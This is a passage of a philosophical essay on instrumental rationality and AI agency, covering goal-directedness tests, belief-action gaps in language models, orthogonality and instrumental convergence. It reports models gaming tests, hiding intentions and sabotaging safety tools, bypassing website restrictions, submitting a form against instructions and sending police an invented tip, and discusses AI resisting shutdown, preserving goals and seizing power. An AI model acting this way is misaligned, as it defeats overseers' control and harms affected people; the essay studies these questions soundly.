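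Later work suggests that AI systems might sometimes pursue reward. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that an experimental model it had trained on real coding tasks from Claude's development had begun to hide its intentions and sabotage safety tools, though nobody had trained or told it to. IBTimes UK described the model's goal in its headline, *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*. But Turner's definition requires a choice between the reward and the task, and a model's account of its own goal is weaker evidence than such a choice. A model that games the tests of its code may be trying to pass them rather than to get the reward for passing.

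De Font Reaulx finds a similar tension in theories that treat people and animals as reinforcement learners. These theories require reward to be simple enough for an innate signal to supply, but also to be what the agent is trying to achieve. A sweet taste could meet the first requirement without being what the agent is trying to achieve.

### A stored policy and a planner

Two systems stand at a fork where going left yields 10 and going right yields 4. One has a *stored policy*, a fixed rule for what to do in each situation. Its rule for the fork is to go left, which it learned in training because going left yielded more. The other is a *planner*, which has a list of what each direction yields, compares the numbers, and chooses the direction with the larger one. Both systems go left and get 10.

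If we swap the outcomes and tell both systems, the stored policy still goes left and gets 4, while the planner goes right and gets 10. Before the swap, an observer could have said of either system that it went left in order to get 10. The swap shows that this explanation was correct only for the planner, much as outcome devaluation in rats distinguishes a goal-directed action from a habit.

It matters that the systems are told, because an uninformed planner would also have gone left and got 4. Its mistake would have been the same kind as that of the driver who takes the wrong interstate to Memphis. The stored policy, however, goes left because it has no way to use the information.

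Engineers could add a rule to the stored policy to go right when it receives a signal that the outcomes have been swapped. It would then pass this test, but it could fail after a different change. Suppose that left yields 10 again but now has a toll of 7, while right yields 4 for free. A planner that subtracts costs will go right, because 4 is more than 3, but the stored policy will need another rule. In principle, enough rules could match the planner on any finite set of tests, but the number needed soon becomes unmanageable. With twenty turnings and ten possible payoffs for each, there are 10²⁰ arrangements. If a system handles many unfamiliar changes correctly, it is therefore reasonable to think that it works out what its actions will achieve.

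### Adaptation as a test of agency

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea to define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to plug a pipe reduces the flow of water as well as anything could, but it is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

Their main example is a mouse on ice, in the middle of three squares. The mouse goes the way it chooses three times in four and otherwise slips in the opposite direction. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70%, and if it chooses left, its chance is 30%. An agent would choose left if it learned that the cheese was now usually on the left. It would also choose left if the cheese was still usually on the right but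 the ice became so slippery that the agent went the wrong way three times in four. Most of Hershberger's chicks failed at a similar problem.

The definition also gives a causal test for distinguishing means from ends. Suppose an experimenter breaks the link between where the mouse stands and whether it gets cheese. If the mouse then stops adapting to changes in the ice, its position mattered to it only as a means. If it keeps adapting to changes in the cheese's location, even when getting the cheese leads to nothing further, it was pursuing the cheese for its own sake. A mechanist can welcome this test because it depends only on how changing one thing affects another.

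By this definition, a thermostat on its own is not an agent. If somebody replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still turn the cooler on in a cold room. But designers who knew about the cooler would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. Similarly, they count reinforcement learning training as an agent, but generally not the resulting frozen policy. This gives the correct result for the stored policy at the fork, since retraining would teach it to go right. Language models are a less clear case. Their parameters are also frozen in use, but a model can read that the outcomes have been swapped and respond. If reading counts as finding out about a change, a frozen model can adapt in the relevant way.

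Kenton and colleagues proved that their procedure correctly identifies agents and their goals under certain assumptions, including that every agent always chooses the best policy available to it. This idealization is reasonable for finding agents, but it excludes the guest in the burning hotel. Their definition therefore makes the pattern of purposive explanation more precise without providing a requirement that an agent could violate.

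### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

Other tests ask how well a goal predicts what a system does, following Dennett's idea of the intentional stance. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compared two kinds of description. A *device* description maps a system's inputs directly to its outputs, while an *agent* description gives a goal and assumes that the system mostly takes the best steps towards it. They gave the two kinds equal initial probability and used Bayes' rule to update on the system's movements:

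P(agent | movements) = P(movements | agent) / [P(movements | agent) + P(movements | device)]

They tried this on a triangle that moved around a grid containing four coloured balloons. The scores below are negative logarithms of the probability that each description gave to the triangle's movements, so lower is better.

| What the triangle did | Device score | Agent score |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
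| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, which was 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Headed for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

For the straight path, the difference of 6.85 makes the agent description about 900 times as probable as the device description. The path that changed direction had an agent score of 30.3 only because the agent description allowed changes of goal. With a fixed goal, its agent score was 92.1 and the device description scored better. Whether something counts as an agent can therefore depend on how often the observer assumes agents change goals.

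Orseau and colleagues accept that the result depends on the observer, and they note that a goal description can suit a system that only reacts. Their example is a network from AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network can play at a high level without searching ahead, and saying that it wants to win is much simpler than listing its parameters. Kenton and colleagues object that the test uses only what a system actually does, so it might classify their rock as an agent. It also cannot distinguish the stored policy from the planner while both are going left.

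In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) proposed a measure on a continuous scale, called maximum-entropy goal-directedness. For a given goal, they consider every level of success that a system could have. For each level, they construct the policy that achieves it while being as random as possible in other respects, which avoids assuming anything more about the system. They then find whichever of these policies, *p*, best predicts the system's actions, and compare it with random guessing. For a single decision with *n* options:

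goal-directedness = maximum over *p* of the average of [log *p*(action | situation) − log(1/*n*)]

Suppose a mouse can see which of two sides the cheese is on. If it goes to the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction of its behaviour has an average log-probability of −0.50. Guessing has −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. If it always goes to the cheese, it scores 0.69, the maximum with two options. But it also scores 0.69 if it always goes *away* from the cheese, because the goal predicts its behaviour just as well. A hotel guest who always did the opposite of what his end required would therefore count as fully goal-directed. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could give such behaviour a negative score instead.

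At the fork, the stored policy and the planner both score 0.69 before the swap. They still score 0.69 after it, because the stored policy now reliably takes the worse option. The measure separates them only if we consider both arrangements together. If each arrangement occurs half the time and both systems can observe which one they face, the planner still scores 0.69, but the stored policy scores 0 because knowing where the 10 is does not help to predict where the policy will go. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this kind of limit. Their measure covers only the circumstances in which somebody observed the system, so a false goal can score as well as the true one if the two always coincided in those circumstances.

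The result also depends on which outcomes the observer considers. Any system without randomness gets the maximum score relative to its own actions, so measuring how far a language model is directed at producing the text it produces would be uninformative. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) finds further problems with this measure and with looking for goals inside a system, and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. This seems right about a single score for how goal-directed a system is, but whether the system at the fork goes left or right after the swap does not depend on the observer.

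### Keys, doors and blocks

Language models have reliably taken the means to a goal in simple settings. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small OpenAI model, move through grids to a goal square. Reflecting or rotating a grid, or swapping the start with the goal, made no significant difference to its performance, so it was not just defaulting to certain movements. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs.

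When the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its inefficient moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, picking up the useless key resembled the overtrained rat's lever-pressing more than a step towards the goal.

They also trained a second network to reconstruct a map of the grid from the model's internal activity. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were inefficient on the real grid would have been efficient on the reconstructed one. In these cases the model seems to have chosen a sensible means given a mistaken picture of where things were. But the model may not use the reconstructed map. Altering the activity in a single layer of the model did not reliably change its choices.

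A model can also have an ability and not use it fully. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compared what a model achieved with what its abilities would have allowed:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

If random stacking produces a 15 cm tower, a model's abilities would allow an 18 cm tower, and the model builds a 17 cm tower, its score is two-thirds. A model that is bad at measuring can still score 1 by building the tallest tower its abilities allow.

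Eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic attempted tasks with three to five blocks, 30 times per task for each number of blocks. In some tasks the models first had to measure the blocks' heights. The measurements were unreliable, but the models could repeat them. Every model measured each block significantly fewer times when measuring was a step in building something than when it was the whole task, and most then built worse towers than they could have. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably measure them several times, and continued without doing so.

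The model did not clearly violate the instrumental principle, although it resembles the woman who stays in her chair while her train leaves. No single extra measurement was necessary for a good result, so its failure was more like that of Tenenbaum's writer, who could miss any one morning and still succeed. The researchers also tested only the pursuit of the stated goal. Developers may have trained these models to be brief and finish promptly, in which case stopping early could have served another goal. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they were still worse than its abilities allowed.

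### Stating the best action and taking another

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) found what seems to be a clearer gap between a model's reasoning and its action. Their models faced a row of buttons that paid different average amounts, and had to earn as much as possible without knowing which button was best. Under a standard rule for such problems, the player adds a bonus to each button's average payout so far, then presses the button with the highest total. The bonus is larger the less often the player has pressed that button. The researchers told Gemma 2, a Google model with 27 billion parameters, to write out this rule, do the calculation and act on the result.

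In 64 versions of the game with 50 presses each, the model correctly calculated which button to press 87% of the time. But when it did, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, by the researchers' count. In 58% of cases it pressed the best button it had already tried.

Here a particular button *was* necessary for following the instruction, and the model had just identified it. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes gaps of this kind to the design of the networks, which engineers did not build to carry out algorithms step by step while keeping track of values. A model would then be like someone who understands long division but loses her place. This explanation fits a model that miscalculates better than one that calculates correctly and then presses a different button. Gemma may instead have had a strong tendency to repeat whatever had earlier brought high rewards,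 as the chimpanzee Sheba kept pointing to the fuller dish. When the researchers had the model try every button at the start, it did almost as well as the standard rule.

*PaperGuide* (2026) repeated the test with smaller models and three options. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reasoned correctly on only 13.7% of steps and chose the right option on 41.6% of those steps. A version trained to read scientific papers reasoned correctly on 16.5% of steps and chose the right option on 50.3% of those. Random choice among three options would be right a third of the time, so the first model's reasoning seems to have had little influence on its choices.

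In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (October 2026), Okcu, Wang and colleagues looked for the same problem inside gpt-oss-20b. Suppose that a system at the fork is 90% confident that left yields 10 and right yields 4, and 10% confident of the reverse. Going left is then worth 9.4 on average and going right 4.6. If the system goes right, its *belief-action gap* is 4.8, the average value it gives up according to its own beliefs. If it goes left, the gap is zero, even if the outcomes turn out to be reversed.

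Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the model had to answer immediately and 0.268 when it reasoned first. Its reconstructed beliefs about its location became less precise after reasoning, so a better understanding of the grid does not explain the improvement. In three examples, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and chose that direction anyway.

These numbers are not direct evidence that the model neglected means to its ends. The researchers inferred the model's values from its choices, and their estimate predicted only 45.2% of new choices after reasoning, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. Some of the gap may therefore come from a poor estimate. If the estimate had fitted every choice, there would have been no gap, which is the same difficulty Korsgaard raised about inferring people's ends from their actions. The reports that a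 direction was blocked also came from separate runs, so they show that the model could give the right answer when asked, but not that it had the answer available when it moved.

Models' stated preferences are no better a guide to their ends. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) found that a range of recent models did not act to obtain what they seemed to prefer, though it did not cover the latest and strongest ones. A preference that never affects action is closer to a wish than to an end. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), where models chose their own goals, most favoured easy goals more than people did and tended to pick whichever goal came first in the list. If reordering the list changes what a model pursues, the model may be choosing because it was asked to, without having cared about any of the options beforehand.

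### Several descriptions of one detour

Anthropic reported in October 2026 that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the company described most of this behaviour as persistence, in which a model that could not finish a task worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In one case, a university's online tool returned an error, and the model exploited a flaw in the site to complete its calculation.

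A natural explanation is that the model took the detour as a means to finishing the calculation. Another is that training may have taught it to work around obstacles regardless of what that achieved. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that Anthropic said it was removing or fixing training environments that rewarded models for working around restrictions. One could test the two explanations by giving the model the result of the calculation before it reached the obstacle. If it did not look for a way around, the detour depended on the unfinished task. If it still looked for one, the behaviour would be more like a habit. Both explanations could also be partly true, since rewarding workarounds in training might produce a model that is good at finding means.

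Other cases in the report need different descriptions. Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final submission of a form, but submitted it because it expected another confirmation page. If that explanation is right, the model acted on a false belief, and its attitudes may have been coherent. In a separate run, the same model sent the police an invented tip while working through example tasks on web pages. Anthropic thought the model was producing sample content, not trying to deceive anyone. The message could have misled the police either way, but it was a means to misleading them only if the model was trying to do so.

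Even if the model in the university case was taking a means to an end, instrumental rationality did not require the detour. The wide form of the instrumental principle allows an agent to give up its end, so the model would have been just as coherent if it had stopped and reported the error.

### Which accounts would count these systems as rational?

On the Humean account, the planner has nearly everything it needs to have an end. It ranks outcomes, has information about what leads to them, and reliably acts on both. If a rat presses a lever in order to eat, it is hard to deny that the planner goes right in order to get 10. Somebody might object, as Long did about the mechanical dog, that the planner has no experience, so nothing matters to it and its ranking is not a desire. A Humean who agrees must revise the account so that desire requires feeling as well as dispositions.

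The error condition is harder for the planner to meet. Its numbers may be wrong, but if they are right and it compares them correctly, it can take the smaller one only if some part of it breaks down. Engineers would call the breakdown an error by their own standard, because they built the planner to take the larger number. On Kantian accounts, the planner is therefore more like Kant's turnspit than like an agent that commits itself to an end. Korsgaard would say that the instrumental principle describes the planner but does not guide it.

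Language models seem better candidates for irrationality, because a model can write down what it is trying to do and what this requires, and then do something else. But models learn from human writing, in which people often say they should do one thing and then do another. The sentence about taking more measurements may have come from imitating such writing rather than from any commitment to accuracy. The case for irrationality would be stronger if the model also treated the mismatch as a problem. Researchers could show a model its calculation beside its choice, without saying which was wrong, and see whether it changed its choice, found a mistake in the calculation or gave up the task. If it consistently resolved such mismatches across unfamiliar tasks, it would be doing much of what distinguishes the hotel guest from the thirsty rat. McDowell would still ask whether it could step back and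 consider whether its reasons were good, and writing sentences about reasons does not settle that.

A cognitivist would look for the fault in the model's expectations about itself. If Gemma's calculation ends in a forecast that it will press the blue button, and it presses the green one, the forecast was false. But engineers could remove this fault by training the model to predict that it will ignore its own calculation. Its forecasts would then be accurate, and it would play the game as badly as before. This is Brunero's objection again, and it may be easier to see with a machine, because engineers could actually correct the forecasts instead of the play.

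Action-first accounts raise a difficulty about time. At each step in Okcu and colleagues' experiment, the model received the current grid and a note of whether it had the key, but no record of its earlier positions or moves. A person who fetches a key to open a door performs one action that lasts several minutes, whereas the model produced separate answers connected only by the instruction and the state of the grid. One could attribute the pursuit to the whole arrangement of model, instruction and grid, which did last for the whole journey, but then the model alone would not have taken the key as a means to the goal. Systems that keep notes on their progress and return to them are closer to Tenenbaum's writer, who works towards the same book on each of her thousand mornings.

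## Which predictions about advanced AI depend on a theory of instrumental rationality?

Some of the best-known predictions about advanced AI are that a system far more capable than the ones in these experiments could pursue almost any end, would try to keep whatever end it had, would gather resources, and would resist anyone who tried to switch it off. The arguments for these predictions usually begin from what an instrumentally rational agent would do, so disputes about what instrumental rationality is may affect them too. But the arguments may need much less than a theory of instrumental rationality, since a machine could do great harm without being rational in any sense that Kant or Korsgaard would recognise.

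### Any intelligence with any goal

The philosopher Nick Bostrom called the first of these claims the *orthogonality thesis*. He held that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent pursues for its own sake. A superintelligence, a system that greatly exceeds humans in virtually every field, could therefore have counting grains of sand or making paperclips as its only final goal.

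Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean roughly skill in instrumental reasoning, which helps with any goal. The thesis recalls Hume's remark about the scratched finger and Kant's calculating being, but Bostrom wrote that it does not depend on Hume's view that beliefs alone never move anyone to act. It does not depend on the instrumental principle either, because a system that finds effective plans and carries them out is intelligent in Bostrom's sense whether or not stopping would be a mistake. Even if Korsgaard is right that requirements on means presuppose norms for ends, the sand-counter could still pursue its goal of counting sand.

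Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object to the way people use the thesis. They reconstruct the usual argument that AI could wipe out humanity from two premises:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The first is plausible for *general* intelligence, meaning more of what people have. The second is plausible for *instrumental* intelligence, which finds ways to reach a goal without reflecting on the goal. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion does not follow.

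Müller and Cannon argue that using one meaning of "intelligence" in both premises does not save the argument. If both are about general intelligence, the second becomes doubtful. People can ask whether their goals are worth having and sometimes change them, so a system with much more general intelligence should be able to do this too. If both are about instrumental intelligence, the first becomes doubtful, because a chess program that only looks for good moves has no information about anything beyond the board. It would have to take the wider situation into account to threaten anyone.

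Müller and Cannon give the example of AlphaGo+++, an imagined descendant of the Go program AlphaGo. People who fear such a program suppose it could work out that it cannot win if someone turns it off, that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent, and that killing everyone would improve its chances. They also suppose it could not work out that some things matter more than winning at Go. This limit on its reasoning seems arbitrary to Müller and Cannon.

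But there is a reason to draw the line there. The first three thoughts are about how to win, so a search for ways to win could turn them up, while the thought that some things are more important than winning does not help anyone win. Dung adds in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that the program might have this thought anyway and not care. The orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from goals, not from moral understanding, so a superintelligence could write excellent papers on ethics and still want only paperclips. It could reconsider this goal but might have no motive to change it, because changing it would usually mean fewer paperclips.

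People do change their final goals, however, so Dung has to explain why a superintelligence would be different. Dung suggests that human final goals are basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. This seems doubtful, since a hunger striker is not pursuing food as a final goal. Dung also suggests that the processes that determine an AI system's goals may be independent of its reasoning, even if this is not true of people. This is more plausible, but it means that whether a superintelligence would change its final goals depends on how engineers build it.

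### Would a superintelligence have to be good?

Olle Häggström set out a different argument for how intelligence could lead to good behaviour. If there are objective moral truths and they can be known, a superintelligence would presumably know them. If *moral internalism* is also true, anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is motivated to do it, so the superintelligence would be motivated to do what is right. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards the view that there are objective moral truths, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism.

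Dung replies that internalism is a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgement, not about what moral knowledge causes. Philosophers have long discussed the amoralist, who can give others excellent moral advice but feels no inclination to follow it. A strict internalist accepts that such people exist but says they use moral words without making genuine moral judgements. She would have to say the same about a superintelligence that announced that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, which Dung notes is not comforting.

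Dung is right, and the mistake resembles one that Malcolm's critics found in the purposive principle. If we define moral judgements so that only those that motivate count, we cannot use that definition to predict what a machine will do.

Dung also offers some evidence for orthogonality from reinforcement learning. Engineers can train a system to do well by almost any reward function, as long as the rewards are not too rare. Some systems that play video games have learned to move in circles forever, collecting points and ignoring the game. But this shows only that skill can vary independently of the stated objective, which, as Turner argued, need not be what the trained system pursues. Dung deals with this by using "goal" in a thin sense, to describe only a pattern in a system's behaviour. Dung leaves open whether engineers could use just any reward to teach a system to handle a wide range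 of complex real-world tasks.

The thin sense may be all that an argument about danger needs. A driverless lorry that always reaches its depot and brakes for nothing endangers anyone in its path, even if it has never reflected on its goal. We can restate the argument for existential risk using only this sense. The first premise is that engineers may build systems that bring about outcomes in a wide range of circumstances, even when people try to stop them. The second is that, for nearly any outcome, there could be a system that brings it about in this way. Both premises are about effective behaviour, so the charge of ambiguity no longer applies.

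Müller and Cannon could still argue that nothing could be so effective without also being able to reflect on its goals and change them, but this is a prediction about how capable systems will work, and defining "intelligence" does not settle it. They also accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly. The restated premises do not show that a catastrophe is likely, since they do not specify which outcomes engineers will train systems to produce.

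### Marian and the blue wall

We might be able to predict some of the means a superintelligence will use even if we do not know what it will want. Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that AI systems with very different goals would tend to behave in similar ways. *Instrumental succession* explains that by "drive" he meant a tendency, not something conscious or psychological. Bostrom restated the idea as the *instrumental convergence thesis*. He argued that because certain things would help achieve a wide range of final goals, a wide range of agents are likely to pursue them. His list includes survival, better thinking, better technology, more resources, and keeping one's present goals.

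The argument for the last item is that a system with the goal of making paperclips will probably make fewer of them if it loses that goal, so it will try to keep the goal.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, reject this argument. They distinguish *means-rationality*, which is adopting suitable means to an end, from *ends-rationality*, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. Bostrom's argument can rely only on means-rationality, since it is supposed to apply to agents with any ends. But dropping a goal, they argue, does not violate means-rationality. Before the agent drops the goal, it may be doing everything needed to achieve it, and afterwards it no longer has the goal. They call this the *timing problem* because there seems to be no time at which the agent is irrational.

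Suppose that Marian intends to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that unless she presses a button on the first day, she will wake up on the second with no interest in the wall and will never finish it. She paints all day without pressing the button, and the next day she leaves the wall half white. She takes the means to her end by painting while she has that end, and she neglects them only after she loses it.

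Critics reply that Marian is irrational on the first day, when she decides not to press the button. She still intends the wall to be blue then, and she knows that it will be blue only if she keeps this intention. Pressing the button is a means to her end, but she does not press it.

Southan and colleagues anticipated this objection. They agree that it is normally irrational for someone to ensure that she will later lack what she needs to achieve her end. Marian, for example, would have been irrational to throw away her brushes on the first evening. They make an exception when what she will lack is the end itself, because she will then never fail to achieve an end that she still has.

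This exception is hard to justify. Someone is irrational because she neglects a means she believes to be necessary, and she does that before anyone knows how things will turn out. If a stranger broke in and finished the wall for her, Marian would still have been just as irrational when she ignored the button. Keeping an intention can also remove obstacles to an end. So if she intends a blue wall and believes that the button is necessary, the instrumental principle applies to her as it stands.

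The wide form of the principle, however, allows Marian to give up her goal. It rules out keeping the goal while knowingly failing to do what the goal requires. If she had decided on the first evening that she no longer cared about the wall, she could have ignored the button without being incoherent. Southan and colleagues are therefore right that means-rationality alone does not require anyone to keep a goal. To criticise Marian for changing her mind, we would need a further norm, such as Bratman's demand that people have a special reason to abandon a plan.

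### Ten paperclips a day

Whether a machine would protect its goal depends less on norms than on how it scores the future. Suppose a machine can make 10 paperclips a day and will run for two days. On the first day, it has to choose between keeping its goal of making paperclips overnight and switching to baking cakes. If it switches, it will spend the second day baking 10 cakes instead of making paperclips.

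Let *v*₁ be its goal on the first day and *v*₂ its goal on the second. Under each goal, every item of the favoured kind is worth one point.

| How the machine scores its options | Keep the goal | Switch to cakes | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both days by its present goal: *v*₁(day 1) + *v*₁(day 2) | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 + 0 = 10 | Keep |
| Each day by the goal it has that day: *v*₁(day 1) + *v*₂(day 2) | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 + 10 = 20 | Either |
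| The first day only: *v*₁(day 1) | 10 | 10 | Either |

A machine that scores each day by that day's goal will stop making paperclips as soon as it finds an easier goal. If it could bake 30 cakes in a day, switching would score 40. A goal that gave a point for every second that passed would be better still, because the machine would score 86,400 points a day without doing anything.

A machine that scores both days by its present goal will usually protect that goal, but not always. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* sets out the argument that a pure utility maximizer would never choose an action if it could foresee that the action would alter its utility function, but this is too strong. If someone offers the machine 15 extra paperclips on the first day for agreeing to switch goals, switching scores 25 and keeping its goal scores 20, so it will switch because it wants paperclips.

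Each of these machines takes the option that scores highest by its own rule, so none makes a mistake about means, and we can't tell them apart by checking whether they take suitable means. We can learn a little more by considering what it is to have an end. Someone who intends to make a wall blue ordinarily intends it to be blue whatever she comes to feel about walls, which is why Marian seems irrational. But some ends depend on a person's continuing to have them. Someone who has booked a Thai restaurant for Friday may not mind the thought that she will want something else by then. But a father would object to a pill that would make him stop caring about his children, even if it would also leave him content.

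Southan and colleagues do not propose a scoring rule or predict that AI systems will drop their goals. But if they do not count the ten missing paperclips as a failure, because the machine no longer wants them when they go missing, they leave out the paperclips on which the first rule depends. Someone who thinks that having a goal means scoring the future by it will not accept this, though someone who thinks a goal is only whatever a system is pursuing at the moment may find it natural.

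Developers might have practical reasons to prefer the first kind of machine. A system meant to work on a task for weeks is not much use if it switches to an easier one on the second day. This is a reason to expect some systems to preserve their goals, but it depends on what people will pay for, not on a requirement of rationality. Researchers could test for goal preservation by offering a system an easier goal, making the consequences clear, and seeing whether it accepts.

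### What random desires favour

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to investigate instrumental convergence. Gallow first distinguishes the claim that something would be useful to have from the claim that it is rational to pursue. For example, Gallow would find a billion dollars useful, but does not think pursuing it is worth the time and the risk of failure. Predictions about what an AI system will do need the second claim.

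Gallow imagines a superintelligence called Sia and assumes that we know nothing about her desires. Each way the world could turn out gets a random number that measures how much she wants it. The numbers are independent, have the same expected value, and are as likely to be high as low. Sia chooses the option with the highest expected value. If she has only two options, each is equally likely to be the better one. If she has *n* options that lead to entirely different outcomes, the probability that she chooses any given one is at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, which is 25% for three options and 12.5% for four.

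Even so, random desires make some kinds of choices more likely than others.

The first bias is towards acts that leave less to chance. Suppose that the random numbers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The expected value of an act then has a standard deviation of

σ × √(sum of the squared probabilities of its outcomes).

The standard deviation of an act's value is σ if the act has one certain outcome. If it has four equally likely outcomes, the standard deviation is half of σ, because good and bad outcomes tend to average out. When there are at least three options, an act whose value varies more is more likely to be the best and also more likely to be the worst, but Sia never has to choose the worst. In one of Gallow's examples, the probabilities of choosing three acts are about 38%, 33% and 29%.

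The second bias is towards keeping her desires. Suppose Sia can either keep her present desires and then choose between *a* and *b*, or adopt new desires that will make her choose *a*. There are three possible outcomes: keeping her desires and getting *a*, keeping them and getting *b*, and changing them and getting *a*. She will change her desires only if she likes the third outcome best. If the strengths of her desires for the three outcomes come from the same distribution, that happens one time in three, so she keeps her desires two times in three.

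This supports Bostrom but does not answer Southan and colleagues. Sia uses her *present* desires to compare all three outcomes, including the one in which she no longer has them. Gallow's model therefore assumes the rule that led the paperclip machine to protect its goal.

The third bias is towards acts that leave more choices for later. Suppose that Sia sees ten prizes, one each day, and must take exactly one. If all ten are equally likely to be her favourite, she will take the first only one time in ten. This bias does not always make Sia likely to protect her life, even though dead agents make no choices. In Gallow's counterexample, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which has a one-in-six chance of killing her. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. More possible plans begin with roulette than with the safe option, so if her desires are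 random, she is more likely to play roulette.

Gallow finds no general bias towards resources, technology or better thinking, and concludes that the three biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default outcome. A bias can also make an outcome more likely without making it likely. For example, people who pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they will probably pick neither.

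Critics objected that none of Gallow's models includes an act, such as gathering resources, that puts an agent in a better position later. Gallow replied that the aim was to prove things about every decision, not a particular one. This reply defends the theorems, but the critics have a point about the conclusion. The reason to expect a system to gather money or computing power is that these help with so many things in the world we live in, and a result that holds for every conceivable decision cannot reflect that.

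Random desires are also an odd model of a real system. The orthogonality thesis implies that strange goals are possible, not that all goals are equally likely. Gallow grants the assumption for the sake of argument, but acknowledges that a system trained for a task may be more likely to want to perform it than to want something arbitrary. Real goals also tend to concern only a small part of what happens. A system that wanted only paperclips would be indifferent between any two futures with the same number of them, whereas Sia has an independent desire about each future. If more steel means more paperclips in most futures, the paperclip system will probably want steel, even though Sia, with random desires, might not.

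Sharadin points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that convergence arguments also need an account of what it is to *promote* a goal. If something promotes a goal whenever it makes achieving that goal more probable, then nearly everything of any use promotes a great many goals. A spare paperclip, for example, would slightly improve Sia's chances of picking a lock. A prediction that she will collect paperclips would need to take account of how much they help and what else she could be doing.

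### Promoting mathematics mathematically

All these arguments assume that a rational agent has final goals. Grietzer's *After Orthogonality* (The Gradient, 2026) argues that rational people do not have goals and that rational AI systems should not have them either. Grietzer borrows MacIntyre's idea of a practice and thinks that people act rationally by taking part in practices well, not by directing everything at some final outcome.

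Grietzer takes one example from the mathematician Terence Tao, who observed that good mathematics comes in many forms, such as elegant proofs and clear explanations, but that good work of one kind tends to lead to good work of the others. Somebody who cares about mathematics therefore tries to advance it by doing it well. She could perhaps do more for its future by bribing officials to fund it, but that would not be doing mathematics. Grietzer sums up the pattern as "promote *x* *x*-ingly". Friends deepen a friendship by being friends, and people who care about kindness try to spread it by kind means. Grietzer adds that the pattern works only if acting well now is normally an effective way to make good action more common later.

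For qualities such as honesty, Grietzer proposes a rule for choosing actions. An agent adds a score for how honest the action is to a score for how honest it can expect to be in future. Both scores are capped, and the second has the lower cap. Suppose the caps are 10 and 4. Telling the whole truth now might score 10 + 1 = 11. A slightly less candid answer that makes the agent much more honest later might score 9 + 4 = 13, so the agent would choose it. But a serious lie would score at most 0 + 4 = 4, however much more honest it made the agent later.

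The rule matters for AI because some desirable traits become dangerous if a system treats them as outcomes to maximize. Developers want systems to be *corrigible*, or willing to let people correct them. A system whose goal was to be as corrigible as possible over its lifetime might seize power to stop anyone from making it less so. A system that followed Grietzer's rule would not, because seizing power is not corrigible. *Some Thoughts on Virtue Ethics for AIs* makes a similar proposal, and one of its examples is "promote peace peacefully". A system built this way would care about keeping its values, as Bostrom predicts, but only to a limited extent and only by means that fit those values.

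The claim that people have no goals seems overstated. A mathematician trying to prove a theorem has an end in the ordinary sense, and she can neglect the means to it. Grietzer also concedes that one could describe a person engaged in a practice as maximizing some utility function, though an unnatural-looking one. The rule for honesty is itself a sum for the agent to maximize, but unlike the paperclip machine's rule, it scores the action as well as the results.

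A more serious problem is deciding where a practice stops. Grietzer asks whether an AI mathematician is doing mathematics when it searches the web for new papers, and whether it is still doing mathematics when it takes the Earth apart to build computers. A mathematician also has to get an office and a salary, which is not mathematics. Grietzer suggests that there are separate practices for supporting other practices, but admits that these have the same problem. For example, a marriage counsellor on Mars might serve one couple superbly by using up the Earth. Grietzer therefore argues that general virtues such as kindness and honesty must govern every practice. The system's safety would then depend mostly on those virtues rather than on the idea of a practice. A developer would still need a reliable way to rate how kind an action is, and a system could learn to get high ratings without being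 kind.

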